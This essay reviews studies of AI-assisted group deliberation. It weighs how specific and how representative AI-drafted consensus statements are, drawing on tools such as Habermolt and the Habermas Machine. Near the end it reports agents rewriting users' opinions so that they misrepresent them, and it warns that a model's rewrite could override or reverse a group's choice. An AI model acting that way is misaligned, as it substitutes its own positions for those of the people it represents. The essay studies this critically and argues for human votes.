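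A group discussing wages could agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Suppose its statement is "Parliament should raise the minimum wage to 60 percent of median earnings." A trade unionist signs because her members can't cover the rent, a café owner because she hopes better pay will reduce staff turnover, and a third member because he wants the state to spend less on benefits. The three might never agree on what a fair wage is, but a minister could act on their statement. A drafter can therefore accommodate disagreement by cutting the reasons rather than the numbers.

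Sunstein's argument may not apply fully to discussion groups, because a court has to decide the case in front of it, whereas a group can stop at V. He also describes how legal systems reach agreement but doesn't measure how often people succeed.

Details can also win support when they are concessions. To illustrate how its tool works, *Agora* describes a hypothetical user who adds state-specific terms to a minimum wage proposal and finds that several opponents now support it. The exemption in S could have a similar effect on café owners.

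### Ten ways of writing one statement

Low and colleagues tested for a trade-off by comparing ten ways of producing a group statement on the same ten deliberations. In the method Habermolt uses, AI agents write opinions for their users, propose candidate statements and rank the whole pool, and the Schulze method picks the winner. Three alternatives skip the ranking and have a language model write one statement directly from the opinions. One of these serves as the baseline, and another prompts the model for the most specific position that the majority supports. In most of the others, agents rank candidates that the system produced for the comparison.

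Two LLM judges scored every method for actionability on the five-level rubric. To measure representativeness, each judge read a user's profile and opinion and decided whether the method's statement or the baseline's represented that user better. The table shows five of the ten methods.

| Method | Win rate, OpenAI judge | Win rate, Anthropic judge | Actionability, OpenAI judge | Actionability, Anthropic judge |
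|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, baseline prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One model, prompt for specificity | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Habermolt's ranking method | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| The same rankings, counted differently | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| The candidate rated most disagreeable | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Both judges rated the deployed method's statements the most representative, but gave them average actionability scores of only 2.2 and 1.5. At level 2, a statement names a kind of action but not who should take it. The low scores are surprising because the agents were asked for specific, actionable statements and told to rank vague ones low.

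The wording of those instructions may explain part of it. The ranking prompt lists agreement with the user's values first and actionability third. It describes actionability as taking a clear position, which a statement can do without naming an actor or a deadline, so an agent could follow the prompt and still rank a level 2 statement first. The agents also had to choose from a pool that may have included few specific statements.

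The voting rule seems to matter little. When the researchers combined the same rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each candidate's strength from pairwise comparisons, the results barely changed.

A statement that takes sides can lose support without giving the minister any more guidance. For the last row of the table, a judge picked whichever candidate statement it considered most disagreeable. Both judges found the results very unrepresentative, and these statements were about as unactionable as most of the others.

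### The cost under each judge

Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off, because no method was best at both. The specificity prompt and the two ways of counting Habermolt's rankings are on what they call the frontier, which means that no other method beats them on both measures. But methods on a frontier always show a trade-off, because any method that another beats on both measures is excluded.

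Across all ten methods, there is little sign that more actionable statements are generally less representative. The correlation between actionability and representativeness, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.02 with the OpenAI judge and 0.44 with the Anthropic judge. A clearly negative correlation would have supported the trade-off.

The best-controlled comparison is between the baseline and the specificity prompt, because the model and the opinions were the same and only the instruction changed. The OpenAI judge usually preferred the baseline statement to the one written with the specificity prompt. But according to the Anthropic judge, asking for specifics made the statements both more actionable and more representative.

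The specific statements' win rate against the baseline was 36 percentage points lower than the deployed method's with the OpenAI judge (0.26 against 0.62) and six points lower with the Anthropic judge (0.87 against 0.93). Six points may understate the difference, because both win rates are close to the maximum. A win rate of 0.93 means odds of about 13 to 1 of beating the baseline, and 0.87 means about 7 to 1. If the odds combine as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the deployed statement would beat the specific one about two-thirds of the time with the Anthropic judge and about 82 percent of the time with the OpenAI judge. These rough figures, from ten deliberations, suggest a large drop in endorsement with the OpenAI judge and a smaller one with the Anthropic judge.

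No users voted on any of these statements. The judges relied only on profiles and opinions, and an agent could write its user's opinion without interviewing her on the topic. Low and colleagues found that opinions written this way resembled one another more than opinions based on a topic interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". A generic statement will seem to represent a generic opinion, even if the user would have preferred a definite statement. This could exaggerate how much endorsement a statement loses by being specific.

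Users rarely check these opinions either. Of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agent had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. People may resist definite wording, since softening absolute claims was common among the few corrections. One user changed "always expose" to "generally expose", with narrow exceptions for national security.

### Ambiguity and support among human voters

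Dong and colleagues had human votes to work with, although they measured ambiguity with simulated readers. They expected ambiguous statements to attract broader support.

The researchers first looked at four conversations on Pol.is. One, from 2015, was about how Taiwan should regulate Uber. The others were part of Austria's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate policy and covered consumption, housing and energy. Pol.is divides the participants in each conversation into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers scored each statement by its agreement rate in the group that agreed with it less. If 80 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other agree, the score is 0.30, so a statement needs support from both groups to score high. They kept only statements that at least 20 percent of each group had responded to, which left 63 to 133 per conversation.

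Ambiguous statements did not receive more support. Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter and looser thresholds for responses, and no conversation showed a stable positive relationship between ambiguity and support. In the energy conversation, ambiguous statements had somewhat less support across the two groups, with rank correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 for thresholds from 10 to 40 percent. They call this result suggestive because it appears in only one of the four conversations.

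They then used the winning statements on eight policy questions, including whether to raise the minimum wage, from the virtual citizens' assembly in the Habermas Machine study. To see whether ambiguity could bring opponents together, they selected the 203 sessions in which at least one member had initially supported the proposal and at least one had opposed it. This gave them 1,706 ratings of agreement on a seven-point scale.

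The more ambiguous statements had noticeably fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones. The share of people who disagreed hardly changed, so ambiguity did not seem to win over opponents. Dong and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous statement may not reassure either side about what would happen in practice. The café owner might suspect that "fair" means a large increase, and the unionist might suspect that "affordable" means a freeze.

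### Why the evidence on ambiguity is limited

The simulated readers are a weak point. Their scores correlated at 0.48 with human scores in the campus speech study, and nobody has checked them against people on the Pol.is or Habermas Machine statements. Random error in a measure pulls correlations towards zero. Suppose the true correlation between ambiguity and support across the two groups is 0.4, and the simulated scores correlate at 0.48 with true ambiguity. If their errors are unrelated to support, the expected observed correlation is only about 0.19, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 63 to 133 statements. Random error can't easily explain the loss of strong agreement, though, because it would weaken that pattern.

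A second problem is that the simulated readers were asked a loose question, which let them accept any policy proposal that was merely compatible with a statement. A popular platitude such as V could then count as unambiguous, and the results would understate how much vagueness increases support.

The results are also correlations, and how divided a group was at the start could affect both its statement and its agreement. A group split three to two may get a more hedged statement than a group split four to one, and will probably also agree less strongly with whatever statement it gets. Selecting sessions with initial disagreement doesn't solve this, because both groups disagreed at the start. Dong and colleagues acknowledge other possible confounds, such as statement length and extremist rhetoric. Translation is another, since the Pol.is participants voted on statements in Chinese or German,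 while the simulated readers saw English translations by GPT-5.

Finally, the Habermas Machine analysis covers only winning statements. If groups tended to reject more specific candidates, the analysis leaves them out. Participants also rated the losing candidates, so a researcher could use the same dataset to compare a vaguer and a more specific statement read by the same five people, which would remove the differences between groups.

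### How both results could hold

The two studies measured different properties, so their results could both be right even though they appear to disagree. Low and colleagues measured whether a statement contains an actor, an action and binding details, while Dong and colleagues measured whether readers disagree about how it applies. The statement about the wages commission, for example, could contain all three elements and still leave readers disagreeing about how it applies. People could dislike both binding details and statements whose consequences they can't foresee.

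The studies also measured support in different ways and among different people. On Habermolt, language models chose between two statements on behalf of users, most of whom had signed up to be represented by AI. In the other datasets, people in Taiwan, Austria and the United Kingdom rated how far they agreed with a statement. A person can agree with both V and S but prefer V, so S could lose a direct comparison even if no member disagreed with it.

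Another possibility is that specificity makes statements less representative only beyond a certain point. With both judges, Habermolt's deployed method was slightly more actionable than the baseline and also more representative. With the OpenAI judge, representativeness fell sharply only for the specificity prompt, whose statements averaged 3.9 for actionability. Comments on Pol.is and winning statements from the Habermas Machine may rarely be that specific.

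If this is right, members might prefer "Parliament should raise the minimum wage and help small firms to adjust" to V, because it reassures both sides, but S might lose some of that support. To test this, the same members would need to vote on all three versions. A researcher should also score each version on the rubric and run an application test to tell which property members are reacting to.

### Rewriting the winner

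Low and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants a statement that both guides action and has the group's endorsement could pass the winning statement through a "specificity rewrite". None of the ten methods did this, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would work. The group would have endorsed the statement before the rewrite, and might not endorse what the rewrite added.

Suppose a group has chosen V and a language model rewrites it as S. S mentions Parliament, an increase, two-thirds of median earnings, 2029 and small firms, none of which are in V. The model could just as well have written "Parliament should freeze the minimum wage until 2029 and give low earners a tax credit," which somebody could also defend as fair to workers and affordable for employers. The group met to choose between policies like these, but the model would be making that choice for it.

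The rewrite could even reverse the group's decision. In the earlier example, five members preferred V to S by three votes to two. If the model then turned V into S, the minister would see a definite policy and a record of majority support, even though the majority had voted for V.

Habermolt's users have had trouble with rewrites of their own opinions. In 12 cases, users told their agents how an opinion misrepresented them and the agents proposed new versions. Three users gave up without saving anything. One of them had objected that central planning failed in the Soviet Union, and the agent conceded the point in the new version but still argued for a world government. Users saved the other nine rewrites, but made substantial additions to two of them. Many of these cases followed an email about opinions that seemed likely to be wrong, so the failure rate may not be typical. But a model could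 easily do worse when it rewrites a statement for a whole group and no member is there to correct it.

The straightforward remedy is another vote. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues argue that human participants must take a final vote on statements that a model has generated and refined. The Habermas Machine already returns its revisions to the group, and Tessler and colleagues report that the revised statements received more approval, even after controlling for the extra time and effort participants had spent. This is encouraging, but those revisions responded to members' critiques, whereas a specificity rewrite adds details that perhaps nobody asked for. The revised statements also tended to give minority views too much weight. A group that votes on S should keep V on the ballot so that it can reject the details without losing what it had agreed on.

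The group should vote on the whole text. In the example, three of the five members support the level in S and four support the exemption. If the organisers ask about each detail separately, both pass, but S still loses to V. Separate votes help improve the draft because they show that two members object only to the level. If those two would accept 60 percent, and the two who wanted two-thirds still prefer the revised S to V, it would win by four votes to one.

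If the group is no longer available, a prediction test can help, provided that members have already privately answered questions about some follow-up decisions. The researcher checks whether readers of S predict those answers better than readers of V. But S could pass this test in the example, since the level and the exemption each have majority support. The test shows whether each added detail matches what members want, but it can't show that they would accept the whole package. Until members vote on S, the organisers can publish V as the group's statement and S separately as one proposal for carrying it out.

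A group could avoid the problem by asking for specificity before it votes. The organisers could screen out candidate statements below level 3 on the rubric and have members vote on the rest, so that members see the winner's details before they choose it. Members should also be able to reject all the candidates. Otherwise a group that agrees on nothing specific would have to pick the least unpopular policy, and a minister could mistake that for consensus.
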